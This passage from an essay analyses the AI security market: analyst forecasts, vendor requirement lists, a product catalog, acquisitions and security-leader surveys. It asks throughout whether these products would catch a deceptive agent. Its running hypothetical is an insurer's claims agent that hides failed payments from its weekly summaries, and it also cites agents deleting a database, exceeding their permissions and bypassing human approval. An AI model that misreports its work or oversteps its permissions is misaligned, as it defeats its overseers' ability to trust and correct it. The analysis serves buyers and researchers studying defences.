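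People who sell no security product also use Gartner's terms. Deloitte, a consultancy, describes a lending operation that uses Gartner's monitors, reviewers and protectors, and introduces guardian agents as a potential approach in AI safety. The wiki's author complains that the term "guardian agent" is confusing, since both the supervisor and the supervised are agents, and that it ties people to Gartner's vocabulary. The author uses it anyway because CISOs and boards understand it, and plans to add several of Gartner's required features to the wiki's scheme for grading companies' defences. This is only one case, but it shows a requirement moving from an analyst's report into someone else's checklist within months.

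### A forecast that is almost half "other"

In August 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast that companies would spend $2.8 billion on securing AI that year, $4.8 billion in 2027, and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. Gartner divides the market into four main areas. AI application security protects the AI software a company builds or runs. AI usage control governs which AI services employees use and what they may put into them. Governance platforms keep track of a company's AI systems and the rules that apply to them. AI gateways check traffic between applications and models.

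| Segment | 2026, $ million | Share of 2026 total | 2027, $ million | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | 508 | 18% | 851 | 67.5% |
| AI usage control | 433 | 15% | 749 | 73.0% |
| AI governance platforms | 275 | 10% | 462 | 68.0% |
| AI gateways | 251 | 9% | 429 | 70.9% |
| Other | 1,368 | 48% | 2,292 | 67.5% |
| Total | 2,835 | 100% | 4,783 | 68.7% |

Gartner calls AI application security the largest category, but "other" is 2.7 times as large, and the announcement gives no breakdown of it. The "other" category might include guardian agents, model testing, or ordinary security products with a new AI feature. Readers therefore can't tell from the published figures how much companies spend to guard against AI systems that misbehave without an attacker. All five segments also grow at similar rates. Gartner may expect them to grow together, or it may know too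 little about such a young market to distinguish their growth rates.

The announcement focuses on attackers again. Gartner attributes the growth to new vulnerabilities, attacks through third-party software and increasingly sophisticated threats, and predicts that by 2029 over half of successful cyberattacks on AI agents will exploit prompt injections and weak access controls. This is compatible with the 80% prediction, which covered all unauthorised transactions and not only attacks. But each prediction could give a CISO a different idea of what to buy.

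Forecasts for markets this young can change quickly. In June 2025, Gartner expected guardian agents to take at least 10 to 15% of the market for AI agents by 2030. According to the wiki, the February 2026 guide lowered that to at least 6%, or more than $3 billion a year. The wiki's author also recalls that Gartner once expected a newer kind of product to eliminate SIEM, which did not happen.

### KuppingerCole's 20 requirements

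KuppingerCole calls its category "generative AI defense". *Generative AI Defense* (Care, 2025) compares nine vendors, from Microsoft and Cisco to start-ups such as Enkrypt AI. The report first describes a wide range of generative AI risks, including misinformation, lost jobs, discrimination and unhealthy dependence on AI. It then lists 20 capabilities that a product in the category needs, divided into three groups.

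| Core security | Governance and compliance | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and block prompt injections | Enforce the company's AI policies | Connect to existing security systems, including SIEM |
| Filter harmful or non-compliant output | Help the company follow AI laws | Run in the cloud or on the customer's premises |
| Prevent leaks of sensitive data | Assess and classify risks | Protect the interfaces that software uses to reach the AI |
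| Protect the model from tampering, poisoning and extraction | Show AI use on a central dashboard | Keep the AI system responsive |
| Monitor for threats and unusual behaviour | Automate the response to incidents | Scale to the whole enterprise |
| Control who can use the AI and how | Keep security settings consistent | |
| Log all interactions | Produce compliance reports | |
| Watch running systems for active threats | | |

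Much of this would be useful to any company that uses AI, and Care's requirement to filter output covers some harm that involves no attacker. But "safety" has an unusual meaning in "Model Safety & Security", one of the seven headings under which Care scores each product. He defines it as "protection of AI models themselves", which means checking that nobody has altered the model, stolen it, or poisoned it by planting bad data in its training material. Qi and colleagues would call all of that security, because it protects the system from outsiders rather than protecting the world from the system. A model that misled every user could still get full marks under this heading if nobody had tampered with it.

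Care's ratings reward products for having many features. He says the product leadership score depends mainly on the "presence and completeness of required features", meaning the 20 in the list. The innovation score refers to the same list. The market score depends on customers, partners, geographical reach and financial health, and the overall rating combines all three scores. Care rates IBM as a market leader even though its product was only about seven months old, had few reported customers and relied on another company, AllTrue.ai, for its core technology. IBM's market score seems to reflect the company more than the product.

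The ratings draw on KuppingerCole's research and on vendors' answers. Care does not describe any common test, like those antivirus laboratories run, in which all nine products faced the same attacks. He does report how many attacks some of the vendors can simulate: over 200 categories of threat for Cisco, over 300 attack patterns for Enkrypt AI, over 1,000 ready-made attacks for Palo Alto Networks, over 2,700 tests for IBM and over 10,500 attack prompts for F5. These numbers are hard to compare because the units differ, and ten thousand prompts might be slight variations on a few hundred attacks.

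Care finds that most products can detect simple prompt injections, but he warns that few can handle attacks that unfold over several steps or arrive inside a document. He also says that many vendors' claims to work with other security systems "do not match operational reality". He advises buyers to analyse the products further and run a trial before choosing, and estimates that about 80% of large companies' purchases include a trial. That is far more checking than Hubback's interviewees described in 2020, although a trial can be anything from a demonstration to a serious test.

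### A lying agent and the 20 requirements

Suppose the travel insurer from the first section buys a product with all 20 capabilities, and the insurer's claims agent leaves failed payments out of the weekly summaries. Nobody has attacked the agent, and the summaries are polite and well written.

Logging gives the insurer its best chance of finding the lie. If the log includes the agent's calls to the payment system, it will contain each failure, and anyone who compares the log with the summary will see that the agent lied. But a company that trusts its agent's summaries has little reason to check them against the log. Care requires a product to keep the log, and he expects customers to use it for compliance and for investigating incidents they already know about.

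Monitoring for unusual behaviour might help if the agent was honest at first and began to lie later. If it has omitted failures since its first week, the omissions are part of its normal behaviour and won't be flagged. An output filter would probably let the summary through, because it contains nothing offensive or confidential. But Care's description of output filtering includes checking facts, and a product that checked the summary against the payment records would catch the agent. The insurer could also write a policy that every summary must match the records and have the product enforce it, but only if someone there had already thought of this particular lie.

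The other capabilities would do less. Tamper protection would detect nothing, because the model is exactly as its developer delivered it. There is no injected prompt to block and no leaked data. Access controls would usefully limit what the agent could do with the insurer's money, but they would not make its summaries true. A formal risk assessment could include the possibility of deception if the assessor knew about it. The five integration requirements might get the log to a security team faster, but they would not help the team work out what to look for.

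Four of the 20 capabilities could therefore catch the agent, if the insurer set them up with this problem in mind. None requires a vendor to show that its product can do so. The insurer would be worse off if the agent lied about something that leaves no separate record, such as its reasons for rejecting a claim. A reviewer might find a pattern in hundreds of rejections, but no single rejection would conflict with the log.

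In the report's 52 pages, Care never mentions a model that deceives its users or developers. He comes closest when he discusses hallucinations, the false statements that models make by mistake. Three of the nine vendors have tools to detect them, and he counts the apparent lack of one against Cisco. Palo Alto Networks' tool compares an answer with the documents the model received. It could also catch some lies, because the comparison doesn't depend on why a statement is false. Cisco tries to detect backdoors, but these are hidden behaviours that an outsider has planted in a model.

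Care had a reasonable case for not requiring products to check agents' accounts of their own work. He was writing in December 2025 for companies that wanted to buy something soon, and a requirement that no product can meet doesn't help them choose. But he included other requirements that most vendors met badly, such as compliance reports, and told vendors that whoever filled such gaps first would gain significant market share. Requiring these checks could have encouraged vendors in the same way, and much of the checking would need only logs and records that the products already handle.

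### Who pays the analysts

Critics often point out that analyst firms take money from the companies they judge, both for advice and for the right to distribute reports. Gartner also offers vendors data on how their market shares are changing. Microsoft, one of four overall leaders in Care's comparison, hosts a copy of his report on its marketing site. IBM's *Gartner® Market Guide for AI TRiSM* offers Gartner's guide alongside a description of IBM's products. TechIntelPro's *NeuralTrust Named in Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents* (2026) calls the start-up's listing an "acknowledgment", although market guides don't rate vendors.

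The firms reply that vendors cannot buy their judgement. KuppingerCole describes its advice as vendor-neutral, and Gartner promises clients independence and objectivity. Gartner also has an ombudsman who hears complaints from vendors, and says in its standard disclaimer that it does not endorse any vendor in its research. The firms can also argue that they have a commercial reason to stay independent. Unlike TRUSTe, which earned its money from the websites it certified, they also sell subscriptions to buyers, who would have little reason to renew if they thought vendors had bought the results.

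In 2014 Gartner classed NetScout, which sells network monitoring tools, as a "challenger" rather than a "leader" in a Magic Quadrant, the chart on which Gartner ranks vendors in more established markets. NetScout sued in Connecticut, alleging that Gartner favoured vendors that spent heavily on its services and had marked NetScout down for not doing so. Gartner denied this. The trial court ruled for Gartner without a trial, and in 2020 the state's Supreme Court upheld the decision because the ranking was an opinion, which the First Amendment protects. The ruling makes such cases hard for vendors to win, but it does little to settle whether payments influence rankings, since the law can protect an opinion whatever the motive behind it.

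Care's report contains evidence for both sides. He lists weaknesses for all nine vendors, including Microsoft, whose products he finds complex to set up and hard to disentangle from one another. He ranks Enkrypt AI, a young start-up, above IBM overall, which a firm that simply sold places to the highest bidder would not do. On the other hand, he finds no "followers" (the lowest class) in any of the four ratings, and each of the nine vendors is a leader in at least one, so they all have something to advertise. The ratings might be this favourable because weaker vendors stayed out. Another 15 companies appear only in an unrated section because they did not take part "for various reasons". They include Lakera, which specialises in prompt injection, so a buyer who looked only at the ratings would miss it.

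Where analysts get their information may shape their requirements more than money does. A list drawn largely from vendors' products and clients' questions will tend to contain what vendors already sell and clients already fear, even if every analyst is honest. If neither group brings up deceptive models, an analyst has to raise the subject alone. Gartner partly did so when it warned that agents cannot be trusted to follow instructions.

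### How fraud became a market

Before joining KuppingerCole, Care was responsible for defining the fraud detection market at Gartner. Zorz (2026), in *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, asked him how the new AI security categories compare with that market.

Care says that fraud was not a product category at first. The problem fell between the payments team, the risk team and the IT department, and none of them had a budget for it. Vendors sold separate products that recognised a customer's device, applied rules to transactions or looked for unusual behaviour. These products became a market when buyers realised that they had to combine the signals and decide whether to allow a payment while it was happening.

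In Care's account, buyers did more than analysts to create the category. His version is more believable because he was the analyst involved and could easily have claimed more of the credit, but it is one person's memory of one market. Analysts may still have helped. Buyers may have come to their realisation partly in conversations with people like him, and other companies would have learned from the name and definition that there was now a budget for the problem.

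Care thinks AI agent security is at a similar stage, with discovery tools, prompt filters and guardrails each solving part of the problem. He expects the lasting category to be products that decide, moment by moment, what an agent may do and on whose behalf, and separate products for detecting prompt injections to be absorbed into gateways and AI developers' guardrails. Prompt injection was the first item on his own list of requirements less than a year earlier, so a capability can remain essential after there is no longer a market for it as a separate product.

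Like fraud in its early days, deceptive models are no single team's responsibility and may have no budget. But a bank can count its fraud losses, because customers dispute payments they did not make. It can compare those losses with the price of a product and see whether they fall after it buys one. The travel insurer has no such figure for false summaries from its agent. Until a customer complains about a missing payment or somebody checks the log, the insurer has no reason to doubt a summary that falsely reports a good week.

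## What 239 AI security products protect

Analysts' definitions describe what an AI security product should do. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, and Sounil Yu, formerly chief security scientist at Bank of America, have surveyed what vendors sell. Their AI Defense Matrix Catalog listed 239 products in July 2026.

The project grew out of the RSAC 2026 conference. Zeltser wrote for SANS, a security training organisation, that vendors at the event said they secured AI, or used AI for security, "sometimes in the same sentence". After a day on the expo floor, he couldn't tell which pitches matched anything his own security programme needed.

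### A grid of 48 cells

The catalog sorts products by what they protect and how. In *The AI Defense Matrix*, Zeltser and Yu divide what companies need to protect into eight asset classes, which form the rows of a grid. An asset gets its own row only if defending it takes methods or tools specific to AI. Zeltser gives totals for the four rows with the most products.

| Asset class | What it includes | Coverage claims |
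|---|---|---|
| Runtime AI data | Prompts, documents and memory that a model uses as it runs | 244 |
| AI orchestration tools | Software around agents, such as plugins and standing instructions | 212 |
| AI agent identities | Agents' accounts, credentials and permissions | 142 |
| AI model | The model itself, whether the company runs it or rents it | 116 |
| AI gateways and routers | Traffic between the company and AI services | |
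| Training data | Data used to train or adjust models | |
| AI-generated code | Programs that AI tools write | |
| AI-workload platforms | Servers and software on which models run | |

The columns are the six functions in the Cybersecurity Framework of NIST, the US standards agency. NIST (2024) defines them roughly as follows.

| Function | Meaning | In the catalog |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set and monitor strategy and policy | Among the least covered |
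| Identify | Understand the current risks | 202 claims |
| Protect | Use safeguards to manage the risks | 312 claims |
| Detect | Find and analyse possible attacks and compromises | 302 claims |
| Respond | Act on an incident | 9 products |
| Recover | Restore whatever the incident affected | 2 products |

A coverage claim places one product in one cell. If the travel insurer's guardrail blocks hidden instructions in customers' emails, it has one claim, under Protect for runtime AI data. If it also alerts the security team to suspicious prompts, it has a second claim, under Detect for the same data. Runtime AI data can therefore have more claims than the catalog has products.

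The catalog includes only products that defend AI systems and are on sale or in public preview. Zeltser says that he and Yu use AI tools to check vendors' claims against public sources. They also accept contributions from others.

### Crowded cells and empty ones

Almost half of the 239 products, mainly guardrails, claim to protect runtime AI data, making this the most crowded of the 48 cells. More than a quarter of the cells, at least 13, have no products.

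Zeltser found few products that help a company respond and recover after its agent has done damage. Some suspend the agent's identity. Hirundo sells a way to make a model "unlearn" something, and Rubrik Agent Cloud offers to reverse an agent's actions. Rubrik's product, if it works, might have helped PocketOS.

Some of the gaps come from the way Zeltser and Yu drew up the catalog. They leave out general governance platforms because those manage risk across the whole business, which partly explains why the catalog lists so few products under Govern. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has a directory of similar size, the *AI Security Landscape*, with 71 entries under governance. It has 238 commercial entries and 40 open-source ones, and the largest group, testing and evaluation, has 110. The directory has no heading for response or recovery, so it can't confirm the gap there.

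Three of the 16 cells under Respond and Recover would probably be empty whatever vendors did. Zeltser and Yu say that ordinary tools can restore an AI server, for example, and the catalog lists only products made for AI. But they do expect something specific to AI in the other 13 cells, and they deliberately searched for such products.

The catalog also counts products rather than sales, so a product from a start-up with three customers counts as much as one from Microsoft. Public sources about a new product often come from its vendor, so checking a claim against them can show that a feature is documented, but not that it works.

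### A deceptive model on the grid

The insurer's claims agent, which leaves failed payments out of its weekly summaries, is hard to place. It seems to belong in the row for the AI model, but the cells there deal mainly with models that somebody might steal, alter or attack. The row's monitoring detects changes to a model, so it would miss one that has lied from the start. The most useful cell may be the one under Govern, which covers choosing a model and evaluating its provider. The insurer could ask the developer for the results of deception tests, although the cell does not mention them.

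Zeltser and Yu also matched their rows to other organisations' lists of threats. They put "rogue agents", from one OWASP list, under orchestration tools and agent identities but not under the model, and "misinformation", from another OWASP list, under the model. The insurer's false summaries could count as either threat.

Agent identities may fit better, because the grid treats agents as a kind of user. In Yu's older grid for ordinary security, described in *Cyber Defense Matrix* (2022), a person inside the company can become a threat. The company must then remove that person, though Yu wants a high standard to be met first. The insurer could likewise treat its agent as a dishonest employee. Behavioural monitoring might reveal what the agent was doing, and the insurer could cancel the agent's credentials.

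The comparison with an employee fails at the next step. A dismissed employee is gone, but the Recover cell for agents calls for setting up the agent's identity again. If the same model uses the new identity, it may mislead the insurer again. The insurer would have to look in the row for models to find the advice to choose another provider.

Some of the definitions behind the grid also assume an attacker. NIST's short definition of Detect refers to "attacks and compromises", though its fuller guidance mentions "adverse events", which could include a lie. Yu would consider protecting an asset only if the company has it, cares about it, and knows that it has weaknesses "that someone is after". The insurer's summaries fail this test because nobody is after them.

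A framework organised by function need not have this limitation. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, from the think tank IAPS, criticises frameworks built around attackers for focusing only on attackers. It credits frameworks built around functions, like NIST's, with resilience against known and unknown threats.

The grid can therefore represent a deceptive model only in pieces. Zeltser, in *Making Sense of Security for AI*, advises vendors to treat thinly covered cells as opportunities. A vendor that followed this advice would soon notice recovery, where two products are almost the only ones in eight cells, but not deception, which has no cell of its own. Yu admits that his original grid could not reveal gaps that nobody had recognised. Researchers have recognised the gap around deception, but a CISO would not learn about it from the grid.

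This partly supports the framing claim, although the authors said on the SANS site that they were not certain they had grouped the assets in their grid correctly, and asked security leaders to help with the next revision.

### What vendors have reason to build

Established vendors mostly extend what they already sell. Companies that scan code for flaws, such as Snyk and Semgrep, now also scan AI-generated code. BigID and Cyera already protected other data and now also protect training data, while SailPoint and Saviynt have expanded from managing employees' accounts to managing agents' accounts. These vendors already have customers, contracts and salespeople, so adding a feature is much cheaper for them to sell than a new product is for an unknown company. Start-ups have had more opportunity in the four rows with the most products, where the assets are less like what companies protected before.

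According to Yu, security for a new kind of asset usually begins with products that show customers what they have. Customers then ask what they can do about it, so the vendor adds protection, often by buying another company. AI security seems to have gone through these stages faster or in a different order, since the catalog has far more claims under Protect than under Identify. One reason may be that guardrails had older products to copy. Zeltser compares guardrails to web application firewalls and to tools that stop data leaks.

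Guardrails are also easy to demonstrate. A salesperson can type in a well-known prompt injection and let the buyer watch the product block it. To demonstrate a product that catches deceptive models, the vendor would need a model that deceives people, and the buyer would have to believe that their own might do the same. But Zeltser warns that similar guardrail products differ more in operation than in demos, and he quotes the writer Frank Wang, who says the industry hasn't "fully figured out what guardrails we should be enforcing". Independent tests have generally found that guardrails stop many familiar attacks, but attackers who adapt to a particular guardrail can usually get past it.

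A vendor only has to add a sentence to its website to claim another kind of protection, while a buyer has to run a trial to check the claim. The products have 816 claims under Identify, Protect and Detect alone, or about 3.4 per product, and only 16 products have a single claim. Zeltser and Yu class about a third of all claims as "secondary" or "adjacent", meaning that they fall outside the product's central purpose. Without those, there would still be more than two claims per product.

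Zeltser has seen vendors advertise planned features as if they already existed, and advertise products that use AI to protect ordinary networks as products that protect AI.

Yu used to be stricter about such claims. In his 2022 book, he told readers to put each product in only one box and called using several a "cop-out", because a product's indirect benefits are "practically limitless". For instance, a vendor could say that a network firewall protects every device and file on the network. The new catalog allows several cells per product but records how central each one is. This is probably fairer to products that do several jobs, but it makes the market look broader than Yu's old rule would.

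### The acquisitions of 2024 to 2026

A start-up can also make money by selling itself to a larger vendor. Buyers have already acquired more than one in ten of the catalog's products. *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, from the analyst firm Forrester, lists eight purchases within 18 months.

| Buyer | Start-up | Year announced | Price in Forrester's list, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | 2024 | about 500 |
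| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | 2025 | 650 |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | 2025 | 300–350 |
| Check Point | Lakera | 2025 | about 300 |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | 2025 | 260 |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | 2025 | about 250 |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | 2025 | 180 |
| Tenable | Apex Security | 2025 | about 105 |

These prices add up to more than $2.5 billion, but some of the estimates look too high. *SentinelOne announces acquisitions of Prompt Security and Observo with equity issuance* (2025), which draws on a regulatory filing, puts the price of Prompt Security at about $180 million. *Check Point announces trio of acquisitions amid solid 2025 earnings beat* puts the price of Lakera at $190 million in net cash. With these two figures, the total is about $2.4 billion.

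Selling early can pay very well. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025) cites a press estimate that the start-up sold for $250 million to $300 million, more than ten times what it had raised from investors. The lower price in the filing would still be at least six times the amount raised.

The buying continued in 2026, often at lower prices. SiliconANGLE's *Check Point announces three startup acquisitions after mixed quarter* (2026) says Check Point bought Cyata, Cyclops and Rotate for a reported total of $150 million. More than half of that was for Cyclops, which analyses security data from across a company's systems and had raised about $6.4 million. Palo Alto Networks completed its purchases of Koi in April and Portkey in May, both related to securing AI agents. Channel Insider's *Cybersecurity M&A Targets AI Agents and Browser Security* also reports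 a deal between OpenAI and Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications.

Not every start-up sold for a large multiple. Check Point also bought the team and technology of Deepchecks, whose software evaluates AI models and applications. Calcalist (2026) reports an estimated price of $10 million to $20 million. Deepchecks had raised $14 million since 2019, so its investors may have roughly got their money back. One sale doesn't show that testing AI pays worse than blocking attacks, but founders deciding what to build will have noticed the difference between the Deepchecks and Prompt Security sales.

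Forrester says the buyers wanted skilled people and a quick way into the market. Above all, they did not want to be "the only major player without an AI security story". Buyers with that last motive reward start-ups for having a product in a category that customers already recognise. The start-ups had reason to sell while the economy was uncertain and CISOs' budgets were tight. A founder who hopes to sell within a few years would take a considerable risk by starting with deceptive models, because the research might take longer than that. But the larger vendors now employ more experts and could let them work on problems that take longer to solve.

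The sums are also small by the standards of the security industry. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) counts more than 420 cybersecurity acquisitions in 2025. Zeltser cites Mike Privette's analysis of three years of cybersecurity funding, in which AI security made up 9% of deals but only 3% of the money. Both percentages include products that use AI for security as well as those that secure AI. Privette thinks established vendors are absorbing AI security, as they did cloud security.

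### Limits of technology, or hard problems avoided

Zeltser and Yu think products cluster in areas that depend more on technology than on people. Yu argues that technology matters most for identifying and protecting assets, and that people matter increasingly as a company moves to detection, response and recovery. Software can block a suspicious email in a fraction of a second, but if the insurer's agent starts cancelling policies, someone has to decide whether to shut it down while customers wait for their claims.

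A less charitable explanation is that vendors avoid hard problems. Both explanations predict few products for response and recovery, so we can't tell from those gaps alone which is right.

The most crowded cell counts against the simple version of the second explanation. Prompt injection is a hard problem, yet vendors claim that more than a hundred products protect runtime AI data. Vendors seem willing to take on a hard problem if they can show partial success. A guardrail vendor can report that its product stopped 90% of a set of known attacks. A vendor working on deception would struggle to produce such a figure from a customer's own systems, because nobody knows the total number of lies.

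This explanation doesn't fit perfectly either. Yu expects the role of technology to shrink gradually, and he considers human analysts central to detection. But the catalog has almost as many claims for Detect as for Protect, and only nine products for Respond. Zeltser calls this a more pronounced version of Yu's pattern. It might also result from how the catalog counts claims, since most guardrails combine protection with detection, and a vendor that has built one can add the other at little extra cost. Under Yu's 2022 rules, a tool designed to block leaks belongs under Protect even if the customer only uses it to watch for them, so some of the 302 claims for Detect might not have counted as Detect under those rules.

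If responding to AI incidents depends on people, consultancies should be offering response teams and companies should be hiring staff for the work. The catalog covers only products, so it can't show whether this is happening. If neither products nor services exist, the problem is more likely to be neglect or a lack of demand.

Tracking the products that vendors have promised would also be informative. When Zeltser and Yu searched for response and recovery products, they mostly found announcements, features still to come, and general recovery tools with an AI label. Vendors evidently think such products would sell. If the promised features arrive soon and work without much human help, technology was not the main obstacle. If vendors keep promising them and failing to deliver, Zeltser and Yu's explanation will look more plausible.

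The best way to test why vendors don't sell protection against deceptive models is to look at checks that software can already do, such as comparing an agent's summary with the payment log. If buyers ask for these checks and vendors still don't offer them, technical limits can't be the reason. If buyers never ask, vendors may see no market, which is one of the reasons Yu gives for gaps in ordinary security. Until researchers can reliably catch lies that leave no separate record, the lack of a product to detect them is little evidence of vendors' motives.

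## A survey of security leaders and the answers it allowed

Vendors have little reason to build protection against deceptive models if buyers never ask for it. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), based on the annual survey of security leaders it runs with the consultancy Accenture, data leaks are the leading worry about generative AI. Respondents had only six answers to choose from, and none described an AI system that misbehaves on its own, so the survey could not record that worry.

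### Six answers about generative AI

The Forum collected responses from 25 August to 1 October 2025 and kept 804 of the 873 after checking respondents' qualifications. They came from 92 countries and included 316 CISOs, 105 CEOs and 123 other senior executives. The World Economic Forum's press release, *Cyber-Enabled Fraud Is Now One of the Most Pervasive Global Threats* (2026), calls all of them "global business leaders". But according to the Forum's note on its methods, they also included academics, civil society and public-sector security leaders, who presumably make up most of the other 260.

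The question was "Which cybersecurity issues related to generative AI concern you the most?" The percentages for each year add up to roughly 100, so each person evidently chose one answer.

| Answer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | CEOs only, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaks (exposure of personal data through genAI) | 21% | 22% | 34% | 30% |
| Advancement of adversarial capabilities (e.g. phishing, malware development, deep fakes) | 46% | 47% | 29% | 28% |
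| Technical security of the AI systems themselves | 9% | 5% | 13% | 15% |
| Increased complexity of security governance | 9% | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| Software supply chain and code development risks (e.g. potential backdoors) | 8% | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| Legal concerns of intellectual property and liability | 8% | 4% | 4% | 9% |

The World Economic Forum's web edition gives the same figures for the top two answers in 2025 and 2026 and calls the change a "striking reversal". It is too large to be sampling noise, but different people answered each year. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) drew on only 321 qualified participants, so some of the change may come from who took part. (That edition also gives slightly different figures for some of the smaller answers, such as 14% for governance.)

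Each respondent could choose only one answer, so as more of them chose leaks, the combined share for the other answers had to fall. The fall from 47% to 29% therefore does not mean that security leaders now worry less about attackers. In the same 2026 survey, 77% said that fraud and phishing had increased over the past year.

### What the list leaves out

The top answer, data leaks, covers more than attacks. An employee might paste customer records into a chatbot, or an AI assistant might show them to the wrong person, and neither leak would involve an attacker. Many respondents who chose this answer may therefore have had a safety problem in mind.

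The other answers leave less room for a misbehaving model. "Adversarial capabilities" refers to criminals who use AI, and a backdoor requires someone to plant it. Governance and legal concerns are burdens on the company. "Technical security of the AI systems themselves" comes closest to covering a misbehaving model, and its share more than doubled in a year. But most security leaders would probably take it to mean protection against attackers. A CISO whose greatest fear was an agent that deletes a database, as happened at PocketOS, would have had to pick an answer that meant something else. The results show no "other" category, although the Forum has offered one on some questions.

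The Forum could reply that it was asking about cybersecurity, and that a model's own misbehaviour is a different subject. It does address that subject in its discussion of AI agents, where it warns that they can "inadvertently propagate errors and vulnerabilities at scale". The six percentages are not a complete account of what buyers fear about AI.

A closed list is useful for comparing the same answers across years or groups. For example, CEOs and the full sample rank the first four answers in the same order. But a closed list doesn't measure how many people would have given an answer that isn't on it. If 80 of the 804 respondents had worried most about agents that do harm unprompted, they would have had to choose from the six listed answers, and the published percentages could still be the same.

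Giving people a list of possible answers can greatly change how they respond to a survey. After the 2008 American presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked some voters which of five issues had mattered most to them, and asked others to name an issue in their own words. In the first group, 8% gave an answer that wasn't on the list, compared with 43% of the second group.

Open questions have the opposite weakness, because people name whatever comes to mind first. A CISO might not think of deceptive models unprompted but still take them seriously when they appear in a list. A survey could ask half of its respondents the open question and give the other half a list that includes "an AI agent conceals its mistakes". If almost nobody raised deception unprompted but many chose it from the list, the main obstacle to demand would be lack of awareness. If few chose it even from the list,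 buyers would be more worried about other things.

### What it means to assess an AI tool

The Forum also asked whether organisations had a process to "assess the security of AI tools before deploying them". The share that said yes rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. In 2026, 40% of respondents said they reviewed tools periodically and 24% said they did so once. Another 29% said they had no process and 7% didn't know, but the Forum counted both groups as "no" when comparing the results with 2025.

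Some of this rise may also come from a different mix of respondents. In 2025, 31% of small organisations had such a process, compared with 46% of medium-sized ones and 59% of large ones. A sample with more large organisations would have produced a higher figure even if no company had changed its practices. But a sample of only large organisations would have reached just 59%, so at least part of the rise is probably real.

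It is harder to tell what these organisations do, because a company can answer yes whether it sends its vendor a form about data storage or pays specialists to attack its agent for a month. The Forum's 2025 edition gives examples of safeguards: listing all AI devices and software, securing training data, and monitoring how AI systems behave to detect manipulation. The 2026 edition recommends protecting data, installing updates, and using strong authentication and encryption. Monitoring behaviour might reveal an agent that misbehaves without an attacker's involvement, but the Forum recommends it for catching attackers.

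The travel insurer from the first section could truthfully answer yes after checking that its vendor encrypts customers' emails, without testing whether the agent's weekly summaries were true.

### How many companies watch their agents

BCG, which sells advice to companies and investors, and GLG, which sells access to experts, surveyed 302 security leaders in March 2026. *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (BCG, 2026) includes a question about what companies do, which is a useful check on the Forum's 64%. Respondents said which capabilities their organisations were "actively applying to secure AI systems, AI agents, or non-human identities" (accounts that belong to software).

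The most common control was a formal AI governance process, at 41%. Only 23% of companies monitored or logged their agents, 17% had guardrails for agents' actions, and 16% could detect prompt injections. The median company had one AI security control. Reviewing an AI tool before deployment therefore seems to be much more common than monitoring it afterwards, although the two surveys asked different people.

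These percentages come from only 70 respondents, so the 23% who monitored agents were about 16 people, and the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower. BCG's article about the survey gives the percentages without this caveat. BCG also says that companies with more controls were far less likely to suffer significant harm from leaks, exploited AI vulnerabilities or employees' unapproved use of AI. Depending on the threat, 18% to 29% of the 18 respondents with seven or more controls reported significant impact, compared with 30% to 46% of the 26 with three or fewer. With so few people, such gaps could be due to chance, and companies that buy many controls may also be more careful in other ways.

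BCG's list of threats has much the same limitation as the Forum's. It divides threats into malicious outsiders and negligent insiders, and an agent that misleads its owner is neither. The list of controls does include agent monitoring, though, and the travel insurer had its best chance of catching the false summaries by checking logs. So companies may get some protection against deceptive models without ever naming the risk.

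### A survey that asks what agents did

AvePoint sells software for managing and protecting companies' data, including AgentPulse, which tracks AI agents. For AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), the firm Osterman Research surveyed 750 people responsible for information management, data security or AI programmes. About a third worked in finance, a third in healthcare and a third in government.

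AvePoint asked respondents which security breaches involving AI agents their organisations had experienced in the past 12 months. Two of the answers have no equivalent on the Forum's list.

| What happened | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Agents exposed or kept sensitive data improperly | 50.1% |
| Malicious or untrusted inputs manipulated agents | 49.6% |
| Agents took unauthorised actions, such as changing data or making transactions | 34.1% |
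| People created or misused unauthorised agent identities | 30.1% |
| A compromised supplier, model or tool affected agents | 21.9% |
| The organisation lost control of agents or workflows | 20.1% |
| Poor logs hindered an investigation | 7.1% |

A third of organisations reported unauthorised actions, which is a lot if the answers are accurate. But the category doesn't distinguish between causes. An agent might have changed data because it misunderstood a task, because an attacker had manipulated it, or because someone had set its permissions badly. AvePoint also calls all seven kinds of incident security breaches, so a company that suffers a safety failure may record it as a security problem and look for a security remedy.

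Respondents also rated their concern about eight threats from agents, including agents "running amok". The most widely shared concern was that an agent would make a wrong judgement or take an inappropriate action that damaged the company's data. The threat that most often received the highest rating, "extremely concerned", was that agents would bypass human-in-the-loop controls, which require a person to approve an action. About 29% gave it that rating.

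These answers suggest that many buyers worry about misbehaving agents when asked, but they don't show that this worry outranks others. Unlike the Forum, which made people choose, this survey let respondents rate all eight threats highly, and most did. This format can make almost any risk look alarming.

AvePoint comes closer to asking about deception than the Forum or BCG, since a scheming model might well try to get around human approval. But an agent with faulty settings might do the same, and respondents may have had only that in mind. None of the three surveys asked about a model that deliberately misleads its users. AvePoint writes that agents act "without judgment or intent", and its chief technology officer calls trust in AI "a control problem rather than a model problem". This view suits a company that sells controls, although it also resembles Rescorla's advice to assume that a model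 will misbehave and to limit the damage.

### Sponsors choose the questions

A sponsor can influence a survey by choosing what it asks about, even without changing any answers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) discloses that Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey of 445 IT and security professionals and helped write the questions. The Alliance, a non-profit, analysed the answers. It found that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations, and only 8% said that agents never did. Zenity's chief executive then described such violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", apparently by counting everyone who hadn't answered "never".

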